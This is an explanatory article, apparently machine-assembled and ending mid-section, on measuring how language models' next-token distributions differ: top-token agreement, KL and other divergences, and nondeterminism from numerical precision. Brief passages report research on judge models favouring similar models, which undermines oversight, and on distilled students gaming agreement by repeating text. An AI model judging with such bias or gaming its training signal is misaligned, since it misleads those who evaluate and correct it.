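# Comparing language models by more than their most likely next token

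## What a language model computes at each step

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Many models in use are closely related. They may be the same design in two sizes, one model before and after extra training, or one set of parameters at two levels of numerical precision. Engineers and researchers compare them to learn whether a copy that is cheaper to run can replace the original, or whether a round of training changed more than it should have. The quickest comparison counts how often both models rank the same token first (top-token agreement). This measure leaves out the tens of thousands of other tokens that each model scores at every step, as well as the computation that produces the scores.

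### From text to probabilities

Before text reaches the model, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

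The model converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates in turn. These calculations depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. The model computes its next prediction directly from the last layer's output activation at the last position only.

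*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a customer-support program receives the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The final activation consists of two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5 (a real one has far more), and the vocabulary has four entries, each naming an action the program could take next. Each entry has its own vector and constant. To compute an entry's raw score, or logit, the program multiplies the entry's vector by the activation, number by number, adds up the products, and adds the constant. For lookup_order, with the vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other logits are 1.35 for escalate_case, 1.0 for ask_clarify and −1.0 for deny_request.

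Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit z and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

The four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and they sum to 19.125. So the probability of lookup_order is 12.182 / 19.125, or 63.7%, and the probabilities of the other three tokens are 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. This list of probabilities, one per vocabulary entry, is the next-token distribution, and lookup_order is its top token.

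Adding 10 to all four logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The difference of 1.15 between the two highest logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their tokens' probabilities. Two models can therefore have very different logits and identical predictions, which is a reason not to compare raw logits.

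### Picking a token

Decoding is the step from a distribution to an actual token. Greedy decoding takes the top token every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so lookup_order would come out in about 64 runs of 100. The temperature setting, T, controls how widely the draws spread: the decoder divides every logit by T before the softmax. Values below 1 widen the gaps and pile probability onto the leader, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal's four logits give these probabilities:

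| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate_case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask_clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny_request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The top token is the same at all three temperatures. If the figures for temperatures 0.5 and 2 came from two different models, the models would agree on the top token at this position, but sampling would produce something other than lookup_order in 13% of runs with one model and 55% with the other.

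Large language models usually generate text by sampling. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text. With plain sampling, each odd token at the bottom of the distribution is improbable, but there are so many that together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. Decoders therefore often sample from only the k most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold (top-p).

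### How a small difference grows

The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Models that work this way are called autoregressive, and their output can be sensitive to very small changes. A sampling decoder can draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose the token whose share of that interval contains it. With the probabilities at temperature 1, lookup_order's share ends at 0.637, so a draw of 0.638 selects escalate_case. If the probability of lookup_order were 0.640, the same draw would select lookup_order. The customer's request would then go to a database instead of a human agent, and everything after that would differ too.

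Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but its output can still change between runs when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran unchanged models on different types and numbers of graphics processors and with different batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware handles together). At one position, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The difference came from rounding. The models used BF16, a 16-bit number format with just seven bits for the fraction, in which adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. The gap in the first run is 0.125 in log-probability, which is also the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, so one rounding step in one logit probably explains the reversal. On AIME'24, a set of competition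 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across twelve such set-ups. The variation disappeared in FP32, a 32-bit format.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16 and found that the two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. For TinyLlama, a small model, they examined the step at which each pair of outputs first differed. The two highest logits were exactly equal in 30 of the 59 cases, so the median gap was zero. For comparison prompts whose outputs never differed, the median gap was about 5.9. Rounding error inside the layers was about the same in both groups. The top token changes when this error raises another token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap, so whether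 it changes depends mostly on the size of that gap.

Longer outputs include more steps where the top tokens are nearly tied, so small numerical differences have more chances to change the text. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compares reference greedy outputs with those of a faster method that checks four tokens in one pass. Of 150 prompts, 32% had outputs that differed by the 64th token, and 60% by the 128th. Setting the temperature to 0 on an online service does not prevent such differences. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the server's load determines the batch size, which changes the order in which numbers are added. When the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard serving software, it got 80 different completions.

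### Reading two models at the same positions

Once two models' generated texts diverge, comparing them position by position no longer makes sense, because each model is continuing a different text. Teacher forcing avoids this by giving both models the same fixed text. At every position, the researcher records each model's distribution for the next token given the preceding part of that text. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar procedure called the Shannon game, in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the right answer, and makes the next guess from the correct text.

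Developers train models in the same way, a practice that *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It also takes little compute. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains that a transformer processes the entire text at once while a mask blocks each position from using later tokens, so a single pass yields a prediction for every position. If the two models share a vocabulary, a text of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand pairs of distributions, each pair computed from the same context.

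The choice of text still affects the comparison. *WavAlign* (2026), on spoken-dialogue models, compares a model before and after further training, using continuations that the further-trained version generated. The same two models might look closer together or further apart on text from the original model or from people. Because teacher forcing makes both models predict each token from the given text, it also cannot show how far they would drift if each continued from its own output.

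Log-loss scores a prediction once the true next token is known. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the token after "refund order please" turns out to be ask_clarify, which had probability 0.142, the log-loss is −ln 0.142 = 1.95. If it had been lookup_order, the log-loss would have been 0.45. A true token with probability 1 would give a log-loss of 0. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A difference in log-loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. Li and Merrill (2026) note in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that an average advantage of 0.04 nats means the better model gives the true token about 4% more probability, as a geometric mean.

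Perplexity is e raised to the average log-loss over a text. If a model gave the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.637 and 0.142, the average log-loss is 1.20 and the perplexity is 3.3, the same as if each token had been one of 3.3 equally likely options. Because the average is per token, splitting the same text into smaller tokens changes the perplexity, and Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models with the same tokenizer.

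Log-loss uses only the probability of the token that actually came next, while entropy uses the whole distribution and can be computed without knowing that token. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, which equals the average log-loss the model would have if the next token were drawn from its own distribution. The four probabilities have an entropy of 0.96 nats at temperature 1, 0.48 at temperature 0.5 and 1.24 at temperature 2. The maximum is 1.39, when all four tokens are equally likely. High entropy isn't necessarily a mistake, since a good model should spread its probabilities widely after "My name is".

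### How earlier text reaches the prediction

The model makes its prediction at the last position, which needs information from the earlier tokens. In a transformer, the most common design, attention brings that information there. Each position produces a query, a key and a value vector. The model compares the current query with the keys of all positions so far to get a set of weights, and the weighted average of the values feeds into the current activation. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the weights for "please" are 44% on "order", 31% on "refund" and 25% on itself. The model keeps the keys and values of every past token in a cache, which grows with the text.

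A state-space model, like other recurrent models, compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size, which it updates with each new token. Memory use therefore stays constant however long the text gets, but older tokens affect predictions only through what the state retains of them. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) points out that this compression loses information.

Hybrid models interleave attention and recurrent layers. Several recent open model families are hybrids, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron and Falcon-H1, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026). Qwen3.5-4B has 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent ones. According to *Tandem* (2026), the model's recurrent state takes up 50.25 MiB regardless of text length, while its attention cache takes up 32 KiB per token, so the cache becomes larger than the state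 after roughly 1,600 tokens.

The two memories also hold different information. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that delete one and keep the other in Qwen3.5-4B and a Falcon-H1 model. Without the recurrent state, the models lost the language, persona and tone that the context had set for their replies. Without the attention cache, they kept these but could no longer report the value paired with a given key. A pure transformer stores both kinds of information in its cache, so a hybrid could match its predictions closely while storing the context differently.

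### What differs, and compared with what

Architecture is one of seven common ways in which two models can differ, and each complicates comparison in its own way.

| What differs | Typical case | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Same recipe, different starting parameters | Individual numbers in the activations no longer correspond |
| Training data | Same design, different text | A gap may only reflect how familiar the test text is |
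| Size | Small and large members of one family | Activations differ in length, and layers in number |
| Further training | A base model (trained on text only) and its instruction-following version | The test text may resemble one model's output more |
| Numerical precision | BF16 and FP16 | Differences stay tiny until a near-tie reverses |
| Vocabulary | Models from two developers | Positions and probabilities do not line up |
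| Architecture | A transformer and a hybrid | Layers may have no counterpart |

Two language models usually differ in several ways at once. Li and Merrill based their study on two 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, because their tokenizers, data and training recipes match closely and they differ mostly in architecture. They also tested a pair from NVIDIA but gave it less weight, because its transformer and hybrid also differ in normalization, position encoding and other details.

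Two language models can be compared on any text without knowing the right answers, but they can agree everywhere and both be wrong. Comparing a model with the world requires a record of what was true or what happened. Test accuracy and log-loss both do this, although log-loss measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, which may be false.

Results of the two kinds can conflict. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, 100 school mathematics problems in both 16-bit formats. Accuracy was 27% in one and 28% in the other, but 19 problems switched between right and wrong, 9 in one direction and 10 in the other. On a set of programming problems, the same model produced identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but the programs either both passed or both failed their tests on 97.6% of the problems.

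## Top-token agreement and what it leaves out

To measure top-token agreement, a researcher runs two models over a text with teacher forcing and counts the positions where their top tokens match. If P(i) and Q(i) are the two next-token distributions at position i, and the text has n positions:

agreement = (number of positions where arg max P(i) = arg max Q(i)) / n

The flip rate is one minus this share. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists the same quantity under the names disagreement, churn, jitter and Hamming prediction difference, and attributes its popularity to its simplicity. The flip rate also requires storing only one number per position instead of a whole distribution.

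Top-token agreement is also the right measure for greedy decoding. Suppose the fixed text is what the first model wrote by greedy decoding. If the second model has the same top token at every position, it would have written the same text. Otherwise, its text would have diverged at the first position where the top tokens differ. The probabilities of the other tokens aren't needed to determine this.

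*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) measures top-token agreement between Qwen3-8B, an open model, and a copy compressed to 5.7 bits per parameter. Over 15 prompts, 6,407 of 6,531 top tokens matched, or 98.1%, so they differed about once every 53 tokens. The highest agreement on any prompt was 99.6%. Every prompt therefore had at least one mismatch, and the copy would have departed from the original on all 15 if it had been writing on its own.

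How well top-token agreement predicts quality depends on the range of models compared. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 compressed copies of one model and 41 of another. Across all the copies, the rank correlation between agreement with the original and average benchmark score was 0.70 for the first model and 0.86 for the second. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were −0.04 and 0.25, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. So agreement can help identify a badly damaged copy but is little help in choosing among good ones. A changed token lowers agreement by the same amount whether it corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong.

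### Three distributions

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and three distributions over it: A = (0.41, 0.39, 0.15, 0.05), B = (0.39, 0.41, 0.15, 0.05) and C = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). In 100 samples from each, the expected counts are:

| Token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41 | 39 | 97 |
| Second | 39 | 41 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Fourth | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A and B have different top tokens, so the position counts as a flip, just as it would if the distributions had nothing in common. But telling A and B apart with any confidence would take several thousand samples from each. A and C have the same top token, so they count as a match, although a sampler would choose a token other than the top one 59% of the time with A and 3% of the time with C. Lowering a model's temperature produces differences like the one between A and C.

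A model that gave distribution A at every position would have 0% agreement with a model that always gave B, and 100% with one that always gave C. Both figures are correct for greedy decoding, but they rank the pairs in the wrong order for sampling, because A is closer to B than to C overall.

### Base models and their aligned versions

The best-known use of the measure compares chatbots with the base models they are made from. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on instructions and human preferences, which many researchers call alignment. To see how much alignment changes a model, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned version of Llama-2 answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding. They then fed each query and answer to the base model and recorded where it ranked every token of the answer. The base model ranked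 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three.

The other 7.8% were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, both models had the same top token at the positions giving the breed's name and weight. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches the manner of an assistant, and that the knowledge comes from the base model. A second experiment supports this more directly than the token counts do. They used base models without further training and put three sample answers and some general instructions in the prompt. In their evaluation, these models matched or beat versions that developers had trained as assistants.

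The counts don't measure how well the base model answers on its own, because at every position it was continuing an answer that the aligned model had already begun well. Lin and colleagues note that without such a start, base models may repeat the question or make up new ones. The difference between the two models' distributions also shrank as the answers went on, as one would expect if the opening words strongly influenced the rest.

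The counts also give every token equal weight, even though a single "sorry" or "cannot" near the start can decide whether an answer is a refusal. At these rates, a 300-token answer would contain about 67 tokens that the base model did not rank first, including about 23 outside its top three. The counts also don't distinguish a top-ranked token with a probability of 0.41 from one with a probability of 0.97.

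Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, tested how much a few tokens matter. They first compared Llama-2-70b with its chat version on school mathematics problems, grouping positions by the probability of the base model's top token. The two models mostly agreed where that probability was high, but disagreed more than 90% of the time where it was below 0.1. Fei and colleagues therefore let the base model write, but had a much smaller chat model supply one word whenever the base model's top probability fell below a threshold.

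Only about 10% of the tokens came from the small model. The base model alone solved 10.0% of the problems and the small chat model alone solved 25.5%. Together they solved 46.2%, close to the large chat model's 48.5%. This fits Lin and colleagues' view that the base model already had the ability. Changing about one token in ten can therefore make the difference between failing at a task and doing it fairly well, so even 90% agreement would be weak evidence that two models behave alike.

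### Agreement between models that are both right

Two models can also agree often simply because both are good. Almost any English model will complete "San Franc" the same way. Agreement is higher on texts with more of these easy positions, regardless of what else the models have in common.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, which studies training one network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). They worked mostly with image classifiers, where the same formula applies to classes instead of tokens. They give the example of three independently trained models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of a test set. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of the examples: the 55% that both get right, plus the 5% that the third gets wrong, if the first makes the same mistakes. The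 second and third must agree on at least 70%, because their errors cover at most 30% of the examples. The second will therefore always agree with the third more often than the first does, even though neither the second nor the third learned anything from the other.

Stanton and colleagues added a control. They trained one student from the teacher of interest and another, in the same way, from an independent teacher, then measured how often each student agreed with the first teacher. The second student was not trained on that teacher's outputs, so its agreement could only reflect what competent models have in common. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the best training method brought the first student's agreement with a teacher made of five networks to 86%. The control students often did nearly as well, so most of that agreement would have occurred without any copying of this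 particular teacher.

They also reported the KL divergence from teacher to student, which depends on every class probability and is the average extra log-loss from using the student's distribution in place of the teacher's. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, replacing a one-network teacher with a five-network one raised agreement from 86.5% to 90.8%, which cut the flip rate by about a third. The KL divergence fell by more than half, from 0.124 to 0.052. These two proportions aren't directly comparable, because KL divergence shrinks faster than the underlying gaps in probability. But KL divergence can also fall when a student's confidence moves closer to the teacher's without changing any predicted class.

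The choice of baseline can affect whether agreement with the teacher appears to track accuracy. Stanton and colleagues found that students which matched their teachers more closely did not always become more accurate. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained a comparison student on the same amount of data with the true labels, then subtracted its agreement with the teacher from the distilled student's. This excess agreement correlated strongly with the accuracy gained from distillation, although total agreement never reached 100%. Their study also varied the amount of training data, so the baseline may not fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

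Lin and colleagues' 77.7% also needs a baseline, such as the share of the same tokens that another developer's base model ranks first. If that share were 70%, little of the 77.7% would be due to the two models' common origin.

When a control model is too expensive, a formula can partly replace it. One option in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* is to rescale the observed disagreement so that 0 is the smallest value the two error rates allow and 1 is the largest. For models with 75% and 95% accuracy, those limits are 20% and 30%, so an observed disagreement of 22% becomes (22 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.2. Another option is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for human raters, which subtracts the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each category.

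### Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a correction for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They started from error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Its observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two unrelated models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach

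c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

by chance. That is 82% for two models with 90% accuracy and 50% for two with 50% accuracy. Error consistency is the excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Goel and colleagues identified two faults in this measure. It counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers. It also considers only the chosen answer, so it counts the distributions (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) as disagreeing, but (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) as agreeing, which is the same problem as with A, B and C. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the final ratio but replaces both quantities used to calculate it.

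The new observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own distribution. For one question, this is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o, and CAPA averages it over all questions.

For chance agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. Now imagine two unrelated models that always give the right answer these probabilities and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With m options per question, they both draw the right answer with probability p̄₁p̄₂. They both draw one particular wrong option with probability (1 − p̄₁)/(m − 1) × (1 − p̄₂)/(m − 1), and there are m − 1 wrong options. Adding everything up gives

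c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions and two options each:

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | First option |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | Second option |

For the first question, the chance that the two models draw the same answer is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. For the second it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The observed agreement is the average of the two, 0.61. The average probability of the right answer is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 for model 1 and (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 for model 2. Chance agreement is then 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21. Top-answer agreement is 100% and error consistency is 1, its maximum, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second.

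A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, but identical models don't score 1. By the same arithmetic, model 2 would score only 0.09 against a copy of itself, less than its 0.21 against model 1, because an unsure model often draws different answers from the same distribution. Goel and colleagues wanted confident agreement to count for more, and they prove that the score is always below 1. A low CAPA can come from two models that differ or from two that are merely uncertain. Scoring each model against itself would help distinguish these cases.

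Their main findings concern using one model to check or teach another. Nine judge models, given no answer key, marked the free-text answers of 39 models to hard exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between CAPA and the mark averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble good judges, but partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its family, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

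In a second experiment, strong models learned from the answers of weaker ones, and gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models had higher CAPA scores. They read this as a sign that models' mistakes are becoming more alike. Rising confidence could produce part of the trend, since it raises CAPA even between a model and its copy. But Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so rising confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

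CAPA carries over less well to ordinary text. Its chance term spreads probability evenly over all the wrong options, but in running English two unrelated models will both favour common words such as "the". They would agree more often than the formula predicts and wrongly appear related.

### Looking below the top token

A simpler fix is to compare more than one token per position. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most probable tokens that the two models have in common. Lin and colleagues used a rank measure, which records how far down one model's list the other model's top token is. Both measures give sensible results for A and B. Their top-2 overlap is 100%, and each model's top token ranks second in the other's list.

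Many real flips are near misses of this kind. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a student and a teacher at 5.24 million positions in the student's solutions to math problems. Their top tokens differed at 13.93% of the positions. In about 63% of the flips examined more closely, the teacher's top token ranked second or third for the student. If those flips are typical, the teacher's top token was outside the student's top three at about 5% of all positions.

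Neither measure separates A from C reliably. If C were changed slightly, to (0.97, 0.015, 0.01, 0.005), its tokens would be in the same order as A's. Every overlap and rank comparison would then be perfect, even though sampling from A and C would still give quite different results. The measures can also overstate a difference. When both models give 97% to one token, the order of the rest hardly matters, but reordering them lowers the overlap as much as it would at a position where several tokens were likely.

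Overlap has still been useful for tracking a model during training. In on-policy distillation, the student generates answers, the teacher gives its probabilities at each position in them, and training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two runs with the same student and different teachers. The top-k overlap rose steadily in the run that worked and stayed flat from the start in the one that failed.

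### High agreement on worthless text

On-policy distillation also provides the clearest case of high agreement being misleading. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that students could reach almost perfect agreement with the teacher by repeating themselves. One student wrote "You are a helpful assistant." over and over. In that text, the student's and teacher's top tokens agreed at 100% of positions, and the median KL divergence was 0.0004 nats.

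After enough repetitions, the teacher's most probable continuation is another repetition. Yu and colleagues built test passages with a controlled number of repeats and found that sixteen repeats reduced the KL divergence 63-fold. Under greedy decoding, the teacher also continued loops that students had written in 93% of cases. The training signal was therefore weakest where the student most needed correcting. Over one training run, the share of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

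Standard on-policy distillation from a Qwen3-8B teacher to a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student did not improve the student's average accuracy on nine mathematics test sets, which stayed at 6.9%. The student's responses averaged 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of them lacked a final answer in the required form.

The problem was the text, which the student had generated. The two distributions were almost the same on it, so a better distance between distributions doesn't solve this. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related change in stretches of student text with low KL divergence. Before such a stretch, the teacher often gave high probability to mathematical quantities, parts of equations and words that link steps of reasoning, but within it, the teacher gave high probability to fragments that only continued the surface pattern of the text.

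Yu and colleagues tested whether training on positions with high agreement helps. Training only on the 60% of positions where student and teacher matched best raised accuracy from 6.9% to 7.2%, while training only on the 20% where they differed most raised it to 14.6%.

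## Measures of distance between whole distributions

Total variation, KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance all use the probability of every token. Unlike top-token agreement, they place A = (0.41, 0.39, 0.15, 0.05) closer to B = (0.39, 0.41, 0.15, 0.05) than to C = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). They differ mainly in how much a token adds to the total when one model gives it a probability near zero. In the formulas, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of token x under distributions P and Q, sums run over the vocabulary, and logarithms are natural.

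### Total variation

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation is symmetric and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Between A and B, the probabilities of two tokens differ by 0.02 each, so the total variation is half of 0.04, or 0.02. Between A and C, the differences are 0.56, 0.38, 0.14 and 0.04, so the total variation is half of 1.12, or 0.56.

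TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. For A and C, that set is every token except the first, and its total probability is 59% under A and 3% under C. If a coin flip decides which of the two distributions supplies a token, someone who sees only the token can name the source correctly at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, which is 78% for A and C and 51% for A and B.

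### KL divergence and its two directions

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

This is the average extra log-loss from predicting with Q when the tokens come from P. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the equivalent reading from coding theory: the extra message length from encoding P's text with a code designed for Q. KL divergence starts at 0 and has no upper limit. For A and B it is 0.02 × ln(0.41/0.39), or 0.001 nats, in both directions. For A and C the directions differ:

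| Token | Part of KL(A ‖ C) | Part of KL(C ‖ A) |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.353 | 0.835 |
| Second | 1.429 | −0.037 |
| Third | 0.406 | −0.027 |
| Fourth | 0.080 | −0.016 |
| Total | 1.562 | 0.755 |

Most of KL(A ‖ C) comes from the second token. A produces it 39% of the time but C gives it only a 1% probability, so each time it occurs, C's log loss is ln 39 = 3.66 nats higher than A's. For KL(C ‖ A), the tokens are drawn from C, and 97% of them are the first token. A gives that token a 41% probability, so A's log loss on it is only 0.86 nats higher than C's.

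The contrast grows if C's three small probabilities shrink to zero, which turns C into D = (1, 0, 0, 0), the distribution that greedy decoding produces from A. KL(A ‖ D) is infinite, because A sometimes produces tokens that D excludes. KL(D ‖ A) is only −ln 0.41 = 0.89, and total variation is 0.59. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) generalizes this calculation. If P gives a token probability ε and Q gives it e^−M times as much, the token adds εM to KL(P ‖ Q), which grows without limit as M does, but the probability it loses, which counts towards total variation, never exceeds ε.

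A large KL(original ‖ copy) can reveal that the copy has nearly stopped producing something the original still produces. KL(copy ‖ original) is more sensitive when the copy has started producing something the original almost never produces. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses KL(original ‖ copy) because its subject is how compression disturbs the original's choices.

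When the gaps between p(x) and q(x) are small, KL divergence is approximately ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / p(x). Halving every gap therefore cuts KL divergence to about a quarter, while total variation falls by half. This is why C is 28 times as far from A as B is in total variation, but about 1,560 times as far in KL divergence with A first.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

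JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

For A and C, M is (0.69, 0.20, 0.08, 0.03). The two KL divergences to M are 0.167 and 0.269 nats, and JS is their average, 0.218 nats. JS is symmetric. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, because M gives every token at least half the probability that either model gives it. No ratio inside the logarithm can therefore exceed 2, so JS is at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. In the coin-flip game, JS is the average information that one token provides about which model produced it.

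Hellinger distance uses square roots of probabilities:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(x) q(x)))

Hellinger distance, H, is also symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. A fall in a token's probability from 1% to zero adds about 160 times as much to H² as a fall from 41% to 40%, whereas both add the same amount to total variation. An excluded token can make KL divergence infinite, but it adds only a finite amount to H². Hellinger distance helps estimate how many tokens someone would need to tell two distributions apart, because that number grows roughly as 1/H². For A and B, 1/H² is about 4,000, and for A and C it is about 4.

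| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.00025 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| KL divergence, A first | 0.001 | 1.56 | infinite |
| KL divergence, A second | 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

A difference that is tiny in one measure can be much larger in another. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a DNA model with a version that compresses its memory of earlier text. On viral sequences, the median sum of absolute differences was 0.0020, equivalent to a total variation of 0.0010. The median Hellinger distance was also 0.0010, but the median JS and KL values were both below 0.00001.

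Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science list total variation, Hellinger distance and the square root of JS divergence as metrics. A metric obeys the triangle inequality, so if one copy is 0.02 from the original and a second copy is 0.03 from the first, the second is at most 0.05 from the original. KL divergence can violate this inequality. For example, KL(B ‖ C) is 1.65, more than KL(B ‖ A) + KL(A ‖ C), which is 1.56.

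### How much a shared top token permits

Two distributions over V tokens can share a top token and still have a total variation of almost 1. The proof uses their overlap, Σ min(p(x), q(x)). For any two numbers, |p − q| = p + q − 2 min(p, q). Summing over the vocabulary and halving gives

TV(P, Q) = 1 − Σ min(p(x), q(x))

The top token of any distribution over V tokens has a probability of at least 1/V, because V probabilities smaller than 1/V would add up to less than 1. If P and Q share a top token, its probability is at least 1/V in both, so their overlap is at least 1/V and their total variation distance is at most 1 − 1/V.

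Sharing a most likely token does not guarantee two distributions any fixed amount of overlap. Suppose P gives all its probability to one token, and Q spreads its probability almost evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, with that same token slightly ahead. Their overlap is then barely more than 1/V, so total variation can come arbitrarily close to 0.75 with four tokens and to 0.99999 with 100,000.

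When two models agree on the top token and both give it high probability, their total variation distance must be small. If both give it at least 90%, their distributions overlap by at least 0.9, so total variation is at most 0.1. KL divergence still has no upper bound, because one model may give zero probability to a token that the other uses.

### Matching draws and speculative decoding

Two independent draws from A match 34.5% of the time, but coordinated draws can match more often. A coupling is a procedure that draws one token for each model so that each model's draws, taken alone, still follow its own distribution.

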